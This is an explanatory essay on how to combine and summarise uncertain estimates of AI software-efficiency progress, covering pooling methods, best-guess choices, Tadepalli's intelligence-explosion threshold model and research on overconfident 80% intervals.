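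Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research, warns in its handbook that when studies differ by more than chance can explain, the fixed-effect average may describe an effect that doesn't exist anywhere. The interval around that average is then "meaningless as well as being too narrow".

A random-effects model allows for such differences. It treats each result as the sum of a common centre, a departure particular to that study, and chance error. The departures have a standard deviation of τ, and τ² is the between-study variance. Each study's weight becomes 1/(s² + τ²), so a large τ makes the weights more equal and the combined interval wider. With only two results, a standard estimate of τ² is half of what remains after subtracting chance error from the squared difference:

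τ² = (2.00² − 0.44² − 0.45²) / 2 ≈ 1.80

This makes τ about 1.34 log points, or a factor of 3.8. The central estimate hardly changes, at 7.4×, but its 80% interval is now 2× to 27×, compared with 5× to 11× under precision weighting.

Even this treats τ as known, and two results provide very little information about how widely such results vary. Cochrane describes a correction for small numbers of studies, which here would widen the 80% interval to between 0.3× and 160×. That is too wide to be useful, since the lower end would mean software is getting about three times worse each year, which hardly anyone believes is possible.

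The US standards institute's *NIST Consensus Builder User's Manual* (Koepke, Lafarge and colleagues, 2020) recommends the most common random-effects method mainly for ten or more results. For fewer, it recommends a Bayesian version, in which the analyst states beforehand what size of τ is plausible. There are so few independent studies of software progress that this prior would have a large effect on the answer. The manual also warns that trying every method and keeping the result one likes best "would be statistical malpractice", so a forecaster should choose the weights and the method before calculating the interval.

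### Errors that the studies share

Another limitation of random-effects models is that the interval around the centre keeps shrinking as more studies come in, even if τ is large. This is justified only if the studies' biases cancel out, and Cochrane considers that unlikely.

Measurement scientists have the same problem. In *Titanic overconfidence*, Dixson, Pintar and colleagues (2026) examined three ways of measuring lines about 13 nanometres wide on a semiconductor sample. The three methods gave slightly inconsistent results. A random-effects model put the 95% uncertainty at ±0.8 nanometres, while a model that assumed a single true value and no bias gave an uncertainty as much as five times smaller. Dixson and colleagues call the excess scatter "dark uncertainty" because it becomes visible only when someone compares different methods. Comparing methods can't reveal an error they all share,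 because that error shifts every result by the same amount.

Studies of software progress could share errors in several ways. Scher took his compute figures from Epoch AI, Ho and colleagues used its scale of ability, and Gundlach and colleagues used its data to decide how much compute counted as the frontier. Ho also thinks none of the published estimates fully captures post-training. He is somewhat reassured that different methods all suggest fast progress, which he doubts is a coincidence. That agreement is good evidence against a mistake peculiar to one method, but much weaker evidence against a fault in shared data.

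A simple formula shows how much shared errors matter. If n studies each have a standard error of s, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of their average is

s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging five independent studies, each with standard error s, reduces the error to 0.45s. If the studies' errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the average has an error of 0.77s, so the five studies are worth fewer than two independent ones. Adding more studies with the same correlation can't bring the error below 0.71s.

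### Mixing distributions or averaging them

A forecaster can also combine studies without assuming that their results scatter around a common centre. In a linear opinion pool, the combined distribution is a mixture of the studies' distributions. To draw a value from it, the forecaster picks a study at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and then draws a value from that study's distribution. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, give its variance:

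σ² = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²

Here wᵢ is a study's weight, μᵢ its mean and σᵢ² its variance, and μ is the weighted average of the means. The first term is the average uncertainty within studies, and the second is the disagreement between them.

The main alternative is to average the studies' quantiles, so the combined 10th percentile is the average of their 10th percentiles, and likewise for the other percentiles. If the distributions have the same basic shape, such as normal, the width of the combined interval doesn't reflect how much the studies disagree. Two studies whose central estimates differ tenfold would produce an interval no wider than two with the same central estimate, provided the studies' own intervals were equally wide.

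Howerton and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on why the sources differ. If each source is a noisy version of the same correct distribution, averaging quantiles removes the noise. If the sources make rival assumptions and any of them might be right, the forecaster should keep the disagreement by using a mixture. They tested this on simulated epidemics, using four models that differed on whether immunity fades. For total cases, which depend heavily on the answer, the mixture scored better in 84% of the simulated outcomes. Averaging quantiles had put a lot of probability on a middle outcome that neither assumption predicted. For the worst week of the epidemic, which usually comes before immunity has had time to fade, averaging quantiles scored better in 54% of outcomes.

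A mixture can be too wide. *A framework for probabilistic weather forecast post-processing across models and lead times* describes a system whose individual forecasts were already well calibrated. Mixing them gave too much spread, so the developers averaged quantiles instead. But nobody can regularly check the calibration of software progress studies against new observations, as weather forecasters can with their forecasts. Two fits to the same data produced 95% intervals that do not overlap, so the published intervals are more likely to be too narrow than correct, which favours the mixture.

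### Tadepalli's pool of four estimates

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, a research organisation, combined four estimates of the rate of efficiency progress. He needed the rate to model whether AI research could speed itself up without more hardware.

| What the estimate covers | Log points a year | Yearly factor | Published interval | Weight |
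|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of using open models at a fixed score on science questions, less hardware gains | 1.17 | 3.2× | 1.5× to 6.8× (90%) | 1/2 |
| Pre-training compute for language models | 0.99 | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× (95%) | 1/6 |
| Compute for image recognition | 0.92 | 2.5× | 1.4× to 8× (95%) | 1/6 |
| Pre-training innovations whose gains do not grow with scale | 0.09 | 1.1× | None | 1/6 |

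Tadepalli gave half the weight to the price estimate because it comes closest to the quantity his model requires, which is how much AI labour a fixed stock of chips can supply. That quantity depends on the compute needed to run models rather than to train them. But the price estimate comes from a small set of open models over a short period, so he gave the other half to three estimates that cover about a decade and measure compute directly.

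The weighted average is 0.92 log points, or about 2.5× a year. Tadepalli assumed that the rate in log points is itself log-normal, which rules out software getting worse. He set the distribution's spread to the weighted average of the studies' spreads. The fourth estimate had no published interval, so he used the pre-training study's spread for it. This gives a 95% range of 0.42 to 2.02 log points, or 1.5× to 7.5× a year.

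He calls this a linear pool, but that term normally means a mixture, and his method is closer to averaging quantiles. The width of his interval doesn't depend on how much the four estimates disagree. If all four studies had found 0.92 with the same relative spreads, he would have got the same range.

Tadepalli explains that he avoided a log-linear pool, which multiplies the distributions together, because it gives narrower distributions more influence. With his numbers, it would have raised the weight of the 0.09 estimate from 17% to 27% because of an error bar borrowed from another study. That is a good reason to reject precision weighting, but it doesn't justify leaving out the disagreement between studies. A true mixture would have included that disagreement without giving the 0.09 estimate extra weight for its borrowed error bar.

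Recomputing the pool as a mixture, with the same estimates, spreads and weights, gives a wider interval:

| Method | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli's method | 2.5× | 1.7× to 4.7× |
| Mixture of all four | 2.6× | 1.1× to 6.1× |
| Mixture without the 0.09 estimate | 2.9× | 1.9× to 6.7× |

The lower end of the full mixture's 80% interval depends almost entirely on the 0.09 estimate. That estimate carries a sixth of the weight, and only a tenth of the probability lies below the interval, so the lower end falls inside that estimate's distribution.

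Whether an estimate belongs in the pool depends on which rate the interval is meant to cover. The version of Gundlach and colleagues' study that Tadepalli used accounts for a total gain of 6,930× from 2012 to 2023, of which a factor of 2,700 came from innovations that help more at larger scales. He kept only the remaining 2.6×, or 0.09 log points a year. That figure is reasonable if compute has stopped growing, but it is only one component of the rate at a frontier where compute is still growing. The whole gain comes to 0.80 log points, or 2.2×, a year, and using it would have raised Tadepalli's central estimate from 2.5× to 2.8×.

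### Why Ho and Scher give higher rates

Ho's best guess of 10× a year and Scher's of 20× are both far above Tadepalli's 2.5×, mainly because Ho and Scher used different evidence and estimated different quantities. How Tadepalli calculated the width explains less of the gap. His distribution implies only about a 1% chance of a rate above 10×, and the mixture raises this to only about 4%.

Three of Tadepalli's four sources stop in 2023 or earlier, and one is about image recognition, whereas Scher's data run from 2023 to 2025. Tadepalli cites the later study by Ho and colleagues, with its main estimate of 6×, but uses it only to check another part of his model. Replacing the 0.09 with that estimate would have raised his average only to about 3.3×.

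Post-training could explain much of the rest. Multiplying Tadepalli's 2.5× by Anthropic's informal 3× gives 7.5×, which is close to Ho's 10×. But this counts some gains twice, because the price estimate comes from test scores, which already reflect post-training. Ho gives no calculation, so we can't tell whether he reasoned this way.

Scher's target differs more, because catch-up progress includes the benefits of distilling larger models. His final estimate for MIRI is near the bottom of the range from his direct method. He also took into account the older studies and the slower fall in the cost of running models, which he counted as a small reason to expect a lower rate.

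Tadepalli's pooled estimate is probably too low for the rate at which total training compute requirements fall at today's frontier, because most of its evidence is old and excludes post-training. It would also be a poor guide to catch-up progress, partly because none of its sources tracks the cheapest recent models. These limitations are not faults when the pool is used in his own model, which concerns the cost of running AI researchers on a fixed amount of hardware.

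### Combining evidence by judgment

Many forecasters combine evidence without a formula. In working notes from May 2025, for example, one forecaster listed rates of roughly 2.5× to 3.5× a year for general tests and text prediction, more than 10× for mathematics and coding, and about 4× from comparing successive models by one developer. The forecaster gave most weight to general ability and settled on about 4×, with substantial uncertainty.

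None of the evidence seemed to account for innovations that help more at larger scales, so the forecaster then raised the rate by a third, from 4× to 6.3×. The increase applied to the logarithm of the factor (4^(4/3) ≈ 6.3). Raising the factor itself by a third would have given only 5.3×, so anyone who makes such an adjustment has to specify whether it applies to the factor or its logarithm.

The notes describe the size of this adjustment as highly uncertain but give no range. If the right increase was anywhere from nothing to two-thirds, the answer could be from 4× to 10×. A forecaster can keep this uncertainty by giving each adjustment its own interval and adding the variances, as in the post-training example above. Judgment lets a forecaster use evidence that no formula could weight properly, such as a suspicion that a benchmark is too narrow, but other people can't recompute the result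 unless the forecaster writes down the weights and adjustments.

The last step is to compare the interval with actual models. OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek's V3 came out almost six years apart. Over six years, a rate of 2.5× a year would compound to about 240×, 10× to a million, and 50× to about 16 billion. In his review for Epoch AI, Ho finds even the million-fold gain hard to believe at first sight, because the two models' designs are not that different. He thinks better data and the growth of some gains with scale could explain much of it, but he is not sure they account for all of it. The comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b implies 2× to 5× a year, which also suggests a rate below 10×.

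Both comparisons cover five years or more, so they are weak evidence against faster progress since reasoning models arrived. They are stronger evidence against the top of Ho's range as a long-run average. A forecaster who still puts 10% on rates above 50× needs to believe either that progress has sped up a lot or that post-training contributes far more than these comparisons measure.

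## Which number should be the best guess, and how do wide bounds affect later calculations?

Ho gave 10× as his best guess for Epoch AI and Scher gave 20× for MIRI, but neither said what kind of best guess he meant, and forecasters rarely do. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) cites Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who pointed out that people asked for a "best prediction", with no definition of "best", may report the mean of their beliefs, the median or the most likely value. These are nearly equal when the range is narrow and symmetrical, but for a range as wide as Ho's, the largest of the three is more than ten times the smallest.

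### Median, mean and mode

Ho's range is symmetrical on a log scale, so a log-normal distribution fits it exactly:

1. The natural logs of 2, 10 and 50 are 0.69, 2.30 and 3.91. The centre, μ, is 2.30, and each end of the interval is 1.61 away from it.
2. A normal distribution has 80% of its probability within 1.28 standard deviations of the centre, so the standard deviation, σ, is 1.61/1.28 ≈ 1.26.
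3. On the ordinary scale, the median is exp(μ) = 10×, the mean is exp(μ + σ²/2) ≈ 22×, and the mode, or most likely value, is exp(μ − σ²) ≈ 2×.

A lognormal fitted to Scher's interval of 2× to 200× has a σ of 1.80, a median of 20×, a mean of about 100× and a mode of 0.8×. A rate below 1× means that software got worse, so using the mode, or most likely value, as the best guess would imply a slight decline, even though Scher argued that progress is very fast.

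The mean is so high because very fast rates, though unlikely, contribute much of it. In Ho's fitted distribution, the 10% of probability above 50× supplies about half of the mean, and in Scher's, the 10% above 200× supplies about 70%. The mean therefore depends heavily on how fast the forecaster thinks progress could be, which is hard to judge. If Scher ruled out all rates above 1,000× a year, his mean would fall from 100× to about 66×, while his median would only fall from 20× to 19×.

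Researchers can have the same problem when they average results. Scher's 57× is an average on a log scale. MIRI's table of results also gives the ordinary average of the same yearly factors, with the same weights, as 3,571×. About 99% of that figure comes from the single level at which compute fell 30,000-fold a year.

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) give a more extreme example in *Takeoff Forecast*. They estimated how long human researchers, without AI help or more training compute, would need to get from an AI vastly better than the best AI researchers to one vastly better than people at every cognitive task. Their median was 95 years, with an 80% interval of 2.4 to 1,000,000 years. A 10% chance of exceeding a million years puts the mean above 100,000 years, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. They ran the whole distribution through a simulation in which AI speeds up the research,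 and reported the results as medians with 80% intervals. They have since replaced this model.

The mode has a different weakness, because it depends on whether the scale is linear or logarithmic. In Ho's fitted distribution, there is a 7% chance that the rate is between 1.5× and 2.5× and only a 3% chance that it is between 9.5× and 10.5×, so 2× looks like the better guess on a linear scale. On a log scale, the most likely value is 10×. There is a 42% chance that the rate is within a factor of two of 10×, compared with 20% for 2×.

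### Choosing a number by the cost of errors

A loss function specifies how much each possible error costs. Gneiting shows which single number minimises the expected cost under several common loss functions. Applying his results to the two fitted distributions gives very different best guesses:

| What the forecaster pays for | Best number to give | Ho | Scher |
|---|---|---|---|
| The square of the error | Mean | 22× | 100× |
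| The size of the error | Median | 10× | 20× |
| Missing by more than a tiny fixed amount | Mode | 2× | 0.8× |
| Missing by more than a fixed factor | Centre on a log scale | 10× | 20× |
| The error as a percentage of the true rate | A median weighted towards low rates | 2× | 0.8× |
| The error as a percentage of the forecast | A median weighted towards high rates | 48× | 500× |

Ho could defend almost any number in his interval by choosing a suitable loss function, without changing his beliefs. Because the best guess depends on the loss function, it is also easy to judge forecasters unfairly. In a simulation, Gneiting had an expert forecast a volatile price that averaged about 1. The expert knew exactly how the simulation produced the price and always gave the correct mean. A "pessimist" gave 0.05 every time. The pessimist's average absolute error was 0.96, slightly lower than the expert's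 0.97, because the median minimizes expected absolute error and the expert was reporting means. An expert who reported medians instead scored 0.86.

For a rate like software progress, the median is usually the best choice. It barely depends on the extreme tail, and it describes the same rate whichever units are used. If the median rate is 10× per year, the median halving time is 3.6 months, and the median share of last year's compute needed for the same ability is 10%. Means don't convert this way. Ho's mean rate is 22× per year, but the mean share of compute needed is 22%, which corresponds to a rate of 4.5×.

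In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond chose the median for similar reasons when they forecast the costs of 53 technologies. The median is simpler and more robust because it doesn't require an estimate of the variance. They also note that if the rate is uncertain, the expected cost grows without limit at long horizons. Even for a technology that is almost certainly getting cheaper, a small chance of steadily rising costs eventually dominates the average.

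Ho and Scher probably meant medians too, or something close to them. Each best guess is exactly at the midpoint of its interval on a log scale, which is where the median of a log-normal distribution would be, and the mean would be much higher.

Some decisions require a mean, but it has to be the mean of the quantity the decision depends on. Suppose a company wants to know how much compute it should expect to need to match a 10²⁵ FLOP model one year later. Using the median rate gives 10²⁴ FLOP, and using the mean rate gives about 4.5 × 10²³. The expected amount is 2.2 × 10²⁴, because slow progress would increase the compute needed by more than fast progress could reduce it. The company should calculate the compute needed at each possible rate and then average the results.

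### Does the fitted curve match the forecaster's beliefs?

Fitting a curve to three numbers also produces probabilities that the forecaster never stated. Ho's fitted distribution implies a 3% chance that software got worse, and Scher's implies a 5% chance.

Neither is believable as a statement about the true rate. Developers can keep using last year's methods, so the compute needed for a given ability should not rise. Scher's measure can't rise by definition, because it tracks record lows. An individual study might still find a rate below 1×, but that would be measurement error.

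The simplest repair is to keep the forecaster's three numbers and place the lowest 10% of the probability between 1× and 2×. This leaves the median and the upper half unchanged and hardly affects the mean. The mode, which was already the least stable of the three, moves below 2× for Ho and above 1× for Scher. The repair matters more for the company's compute budget, because it removes the impossible rates below 1×, which would have required the most compute. Spreading the lowest 10% evenly on a log scale reduces the expected requirement from 2.2 × 10²⁴ to about 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

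The same check applies to the upper tail of Scher's fitted distribution, which gives a 1.5% chance of a rate above 1,000× a year. If he thinks that chance is far too high, he needs a curve with a shorter upper tail, which will lower his mean.

### Three years at an uncertain rate

Many forecasts depend on total progress over several years. At 10× a year, progress over three years totals 1,000×. The range around this total depends on whether the forecaster expects errors to repeat each year or to cancel out.

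If the rate is constant but unknown, the ends of the interval compound as the best guess does. Over three years, 2× per year becomes 8×, and 50× per year becomes 125,000×. If each year's rate is instead an independent draw from Ho's distribution, slow years will partly offset fast ones. The standard deviation of the three-year total on a log scale is then √3 × 1.26 ≈ 2.18, compared with 3 × 1.26 ≈ 3.77 for a constant rate.

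| Assumption | Median after three years | 80% interval | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| One constant, unknown rate | 1,000× | 8× to 125,000× | 1.2 million× |
| An independent rate each year | 1,000× | about 60× to 16,000× | about 11,000× |

The two assumptions give the same median, but their means differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Cubing Ho's mean of 22× gives about 11,000×, which is correct only if the years are independent.

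A constant unknown rate is the better assumption for a forecaster who is unsure because the studies disagree. If Ho is wrong because the published studies misjudged the effect of compute, he will be wrong in the same direction every year. Treating the years as independent would also make him more confident than he claims to be. It gives an 80% interval of 60× to 16,000× over three years, which is an average yearly rate of 4× to 25×, much narrower than his 2× to 50×. Independent draws suit a forecaster who knows the long-run average well but expects single years to vary around it, perhaps because a breakthrough such as reasoning models arrives in one year and not in another.

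Real forecasts usually involve both kinds of uncertainty. Farmer and Lafond treat the log of a technology's cost as a trend plus a random shock each year, and the shocks accumulate. If the forecaster estimates the trend from m yearly changes, the variance of the forecast error after τ years is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. (Farmer and Lafond add a correction because K is itself an estimate.) The τ in the brackets comes from the shocks, and τ²/m comes from not knowing the trend. The two are equal when the forecast looks as far ahead as the data go back, and beyond that the unknown trend dominates. Most of the recent studies of software progress cover only two or three years, and they disagree about how to measure the trend at all, so the unknown rate should dominate even sooner.

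Yearly variation can still be large. In Farmer and Lafond's data, technologies that improved faster also tended to improve less steadily. The cost of DNA sequencing fell fastest, by an average factor of 2.3 a year, and the standard deviation of its yearly shocks was also a factor of about 2.3. Adding shocks of that size to a constant rate drawn from Ho's distribution would widen the three-year interval only from 8×–125,000× to about 6×–175,000×. Drawing a new rate independently each year, instead of keeping it constant, would divide the interval's upper bound by almost eight.

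### Would automated AI research speed itself up?

Wide bounds matter most when a calculation contains a threshold. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli asks whether AI systems that do AI research could keep progress accelerating without more chips or human researchers. He calls this a software-driven intelligence explosion.

Suppose a company runs AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research. But the easiest ideas are found first, so each further improvement takes more research than the last. Progress keeps accelerating only if doubling research effort more than doubles efficiency, because the gain is then more than enough to double research effort again. If efficiency less than doubles, the gain is too small to double effort again, and growth slows down.

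Tadepalli estimates this return from recent history. Research staff at leading AI companies grew by 0.86 log points a year (2.4×), while efficiency grew by his pooled estimate of 0.92 log points (2.5×). The ratio is 0.92/0.86 ≈ 1.07, just above the threshold of 1. A second condition, on capability, is that AI must take over human-only tasks quickly enough that they don't hold everything else back. His best-guess inputs give a ratio of 3.45 for this condition, again against a threshold of 1.

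A calculation that used only the best guesses would therefore predict an explosion. Tadepalli also drew all six inputs at random from their ranges 200,000 times. The efficiency ratio exceeded 1 in 56% of the draws and the capability ratio in 85%. Both exceeded 1 in only 49%, so using the full distributions gives roughly even odds of an explosion.

Part of the difference arises because both conditions must hold at once. For efficiency, the median ratio is so close to the threshold that only a little over half of the draws would exceed the threshold at any realistic width of the ranges. The capability result depends much more on the ranges. Its median across the draws is 2.01, well below the 3.45 from the best guesses, because some of those guesses are not at the middle of their ranges. For example, one input describes how much research time goes into long tasks. Tadepalli's best guess for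 it is 1.31, but the median of the distribution he draws from is about 0.99. Anyone who runs a simulation like this should check that its medians match the stated best guesses, or explain why they differ.

An earlier model, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), also used whole distributions. It starts from AI that has fully automated AI research, and its estimate of the return to research runs from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The median alone implies acceleration, but under the full distribution the probability of acceleration is about 60%. The simulation also gave about a 20% chance that at least ten years of AI progress would happen within one year, a probability that a single run with median inputs could not have produced. Forethought warns that the model is subject to "garbage in, garbage out". Its distributions are log-uniform,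 so within the range, intervals with the same ratio between their endpoints are equally likely. Values outside the range have zero probability, which prevents an extreme tail from dominating the results.

### Which uncertainty matters most?

Simulations can also show which input is most worth measuring more precisely. Tadepalli scored each draw as 1 if it produced an explosion and 0 otherwise. With 49% of draws scoring 1, the variance of the outcome is 0.49 × 0.51 ≈ 0.25. He then calculated how much learning the exact value of one input would reduce this variance, on average.

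Learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty, and learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. The remaining 31% comes from combinations of inputs, such as a rate of efficiency progress that passes the threshold only if research staff grew slowly.

An explosion occurred in 0% of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress (below about 1.9× per year) and 85% of those in the fastest fifth (above about 3.6× per year). The 0% arises because the slowest growth in research staff that Tadepalli allowed was also 1.9×, so efficiency in the slowest fifth almost never outpaced it. Two forecasters who agree on everything else in the model could therefore reach opposite conclusions if one estimates 1.8× and the other 4×, although both figures are within the range of published estimates.

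Ho's rate is for training models and Tadepalli's is for running them, so anyone using Ho's interval in the same calculation would have to argue that the two rates are equal. If they are, the efficiency threshold corresponds to about 2.4× a year, which is above Ho's lower end of 2× and well below his best guess of 10×. His fitted distribution has about an 87% chance of exceeding the threshold.

Ho discusses a similar threshold in his review for Epoch AI. He expects that replacing an old estimate of 3× a year with 10× would raise the estimated return to research "several-fold". That increase seems too large if growth in research effort stays the same, because the return is a ratio of log growth rates, and 10× is only about 2.1 times 3× on a log scale. Ho also argues that existing models overestimate research's contribution, since some of the measured software progress came from using old innovations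 at larger scale. On balance, he thought an explosion less likely after the review than before it, even though he now believed software was improving faster.

Tadepalli warns that his 49% "is not the probability" of an explosion. It is the share of draws from ranges that he chose to span the published evidence, most of which is about past rather than current AI development. His model also leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, which could hold progress back even if both conditions were met. A forecaster who wanted to turn the 49% into a probability would have to replace Tadepalli's ranges with their own beliefs about each input, then allow for the chance that the model is wrong.

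## How often do people's 80% intervals contain the truth?

Anyone who puts their own beliefs into a model like Tadepalli's has to supply a range for each input, and people usually make such ranges too narrow. In experiments, 80% intervals have contained the true value roughly 40% to 70% of the time, depending on the people and the wording of the question. Psychologists call this tendency overprecision and measure it by the hit rate, the share of intervals that contain the truth.

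### Almanac questions

In the late 1960s Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students to estimate quantities of the kind listed in an almanac. *Overconfidence in Estimation* (1991) describes the method. For each quantity, a student gave one value with a 25% chance that the truth was lower and another with a 25% chance that it was higher. Half of the true answers should have fallen inside the resulting 50% intervals, but only about 33% did, according to the results quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025). The students also gave 98% intervals, and 42% of those missed, according to *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997). Their 80% intervals would have been wider than the 50% intervals and narrower than the 98% ones, so between 33% and 58% of them would have contained the truth.

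*Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) describes a 2004 study in which Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman compared two ways of asking people for an 80% interval. One asked for a single 80% range. The other asked separately for a value that the person was 90% sure was too low and a value that the person was 90% sure was too high. Both formats ask for the same two numbers, but in a comparison of them that the philosopher Mandelkern and a co-author cite, the single ranges contained the truth 39% of the time and the separate bounds 57%.

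The format of the question seems to matter more than the percentage in it. In five experiments, Teigen and Jørgensen (2005, *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*) found that people gave intervals of about the same width whether they were asked for high or low confidence. When people then judged their own 90% intervals, they expected only about half of them to contain the truth. That estimate was still too high, but by much less than 90% was. A forecaster who writes "80%" beside a range for software progress may likewise not believe it, and should ask afterwards how likely the range is to contain the truth.

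### Experts in their own field

Students have little reason to know most almanac facts, so these results might not apply to specialists. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) put 40 questions to 43 information technology professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego. Half the questions concerned the IT industry and half concerned the university, so each group had expertise in only one half. Everyone gave 90% intervals and knew to expect about four misses in 40.

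On questions about percentages, experts had a hit rate of 44% and novices 41%. On questions about other quantities, such as student numbers, the figures were 43% and 36%. The experts knew more, and their intervals were centred closer to the truth. But on the percentage questions they gave narrower intervals, which cancelled nearly all of the benefit. When McKenzie and colleagues asked 136 other students to predict the hit rates on the percentage questions, those students expected 75% for the experts.

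An expert's best guess is therefore more trustworthy than a novice's, but an expert's 90% interval is hardly more trustworthy than a novice's. Someone who reads five more papers on software progress will probably improve their best guess, but is just as likely to narrow their interval too much.

Even poorly calibrated people know something about how uncertain they are. Yaniv and Foster let 44 students choose how coarse an answer to give. For a historical date, for example, they could mark a century, a decade or a single year. Hit rates were broadly similar at each level of coarseness, apart from the coarsest, which covered every possible answer, because the students chose coarser answers when they knew less. Across Yaniv and Foster's studies, the width of a person's intervals correlated at 0.7 to 0.8 with the size of the errors. A forecaster's interval widths can therefore be a good guide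 to which estimates are least reliable, even if all the intervals are too narrow.

### Error bars on physical constants

A published estimate of software progress takes months, so it is closer to a physicist's measurement than to a student's answer to a trivia question, which takes seconds. Physicists measure carefully and report error bars, but they can't see every source of bias.

In 1912, Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron with his oil-drop experiment. Fifteen years later his result turned out to be wrong by 0.6%, or three of his own standard deviations, because he had used a faulty value for the viscosity of air (Henrion and Fischhoff, 2002, *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*). Measuring more drops would not have helped, because the faulty value affected every drop.

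Henrion and Fischhoff counted how often a new measurement fell more than 2.3 standard deviations from the old one. If the old error bars had been right, this would have happened about 2% of the time. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, put the observed rate at about 10% to 40%.

Measurements of the speed of light between 1875 and 1958 show that whole fields can go wrong together. *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* (2016) notes that the accepted value shifted by far more than its error bars, and that a dip in the 1930s and 1940s led some physicists to propose that the speed of light was changing. One likely cause of these shared errors is that researchers look harder for mistakes when a result surprises them. Scher, for example, found the errors in his compute figures after getting surprisingly high rates. He was right to correct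 them, but researchers who get the expected 3× may never check their work as carefully.

The largest comparison of this kind, *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016), covers 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. It divides the difference between each pair of measurements of the same quantity by their combined standard error. If the stated standard errors were accurate and the errors followed a bell curve, about 5% of pairs would differ by more than two combined standard errors. The third column below gives the share of differences that an 80% interval would have contained, interpolated from Bailey's figures.

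| Measurements | Pairs more than 2 standard errors apart | Hit rate of an 80% interval | Widening needed to cover 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear physics | 16% | about 70% | 2.0 times |
| Particle physics | 16% | about 68% | 1.9 times |
| Physical constants | 22% | about 65% | 3.7 times |
| Medical research | 18% | about 64% | 1.8 times |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | about 50% | 4.6 times |

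The last row may be the most informative because in those comparisons many laboratories measured the same sample without knowing the expected answer or one another's results. In the other fields, researchers usually knew what earlier studies had found, which may have made their results more similar. Researchers on software progress also know the earlier estimates, so their agreement may overstate their accuracy. The laboratories varied widely in quality, though. When national institutes compared important measurement standards, only 23% of pairs of results were more than two standard errors apart.

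More precise methods did not make error bars more reliable. Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, followed successive measurements of the neutron's lifetime. The errors shrank over the years, but so did the error bars, and the ratio of error to error bar did not fall. The IT professionals and students showed much the same pattern on the questions they knew best.

Intervals for forecasts contained the truth less often than intervals for measurements. Shlyakhter checked the United Nations' 1972 population projections for 1985 and the US government's projections of energy use in 1990. To describe the errors, he assumed that the true standard deviation is the stated one multiplied by a random factor of at least 1. In the data, this factor appears to average about 1.8 for physical measurements and 3.4 for the projections. With those values, an 80% interval would contain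 the truth about 56% of the time for the measurements and 37% for the projections. The 37% is rough because the projections gave high and low cases without probabilities, and Shlyakhter assumed that the range between them was meant to have a 68% chance of containing the truth. He also left out the most extreme errors, and including them would have lowered both percentages.

### Why people make intervals too narrow

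Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman suggested in 1974 that people start from a best guess and don't move far enough away from it. If they are right, a forecaster's interval for software progress will stay close to whichever figure came first, which for many people was 3×, and making the best guess explicit should also make intervals narrower. Yaniv and Foster's studies partly test this second prediction. One group wrote down a best guess and then a plus-or-minus error, while another gave 95% intervals without a best guess. Their intervals contained the truth 45% and 43% of the time, respectively, and the typical widths were almost equal. This is evidence against the idea that stating a best guess makes intervals narrower, but it doesn't rule out anchoring, because people can form a best guess without writing it down.

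Peter Juslin, Anders Winman and Patrik Hansson proposed a different mechanism in 2007. In their model, people recall a few similar cases and assume that the full range of possibilities looks like that sample. But a small sample usually misses the extremes, and its centre is somewhat off. Suppose a forecaster knows of three estimates of software progress, at 3×, 4× and 6× a year. Taking their average and spread at face value, on a log scale, gives an 80% interval of 2.9× to 6×. If the true rate is like one more draw from the same bell curve, intervals made this way contain it only 54% of the time. The standard correction for a sample of three widens the interval to 1.9× to 8.9×. Uncorrected intervals would contain the true rate 65% of the time with five estimates and 72% of the time with ten.

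This model predicts that people's intervals will improve when they draw on more studies, provided that the studies' errors are independent. It also predicts that people will do better when someone else chooses the range and they only judge its probability. This is because the share of a small sample that falls inside a fixed range matches the true share on average, whereas the sample's spread is usually smaller than the true spread.

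Yaniv and Foster favour a third explanation: people would rather be informative than safe. In an earlier experiment, they told people that the United Nations had 159 member countries in 1987 and asked which of two estimates was better, "140–150" or "50–300". Nine out of ten preferred the first, although it excluded the true number. A forecaster who wants to be useful will give the kind of narrow range that listeners prefer. Yaniv and Foster add that forecasters are rewarded for being informative at once, but for being accurate only when the answer is known. The true rate of software progress may never be known, so people who forecast it may never be rewarded for accuracy.

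The wish to be informative explains Teigen and Jørgensen's results best, since people who choose a width that sounds useful will ignore the stated percentage and privately doubt their own intervals. But separate questions about each bound give people little reason to sound informative, and the resulting intervals still contained the truth only 57% of the time instead of 80%. The wish to be informative also doesn't explain Millikan's error, which came from trusting the inputs he had. Small samples and hidden biases are probably the larger problem for someone who combines published studies carefully, and the wish to be informative matters more when that person chooses what to publish.

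### Which remedies work?

Asking for the lower and upper bounds separately has one of the largest measured effects, raising the share of intervals that contained the truth from 39% to 57%. Soll and Klayman thought this works because each question makes people search for evidence again, so they think of reasons why the number might be small for the lower bound and start afresh for the upper bound. Many forecasters also set the bounds before the best guess to avoid anchoring. Yaniv and Foster's comparison suggests that the evidence for this order alone is weaker, but it takes no extra work.

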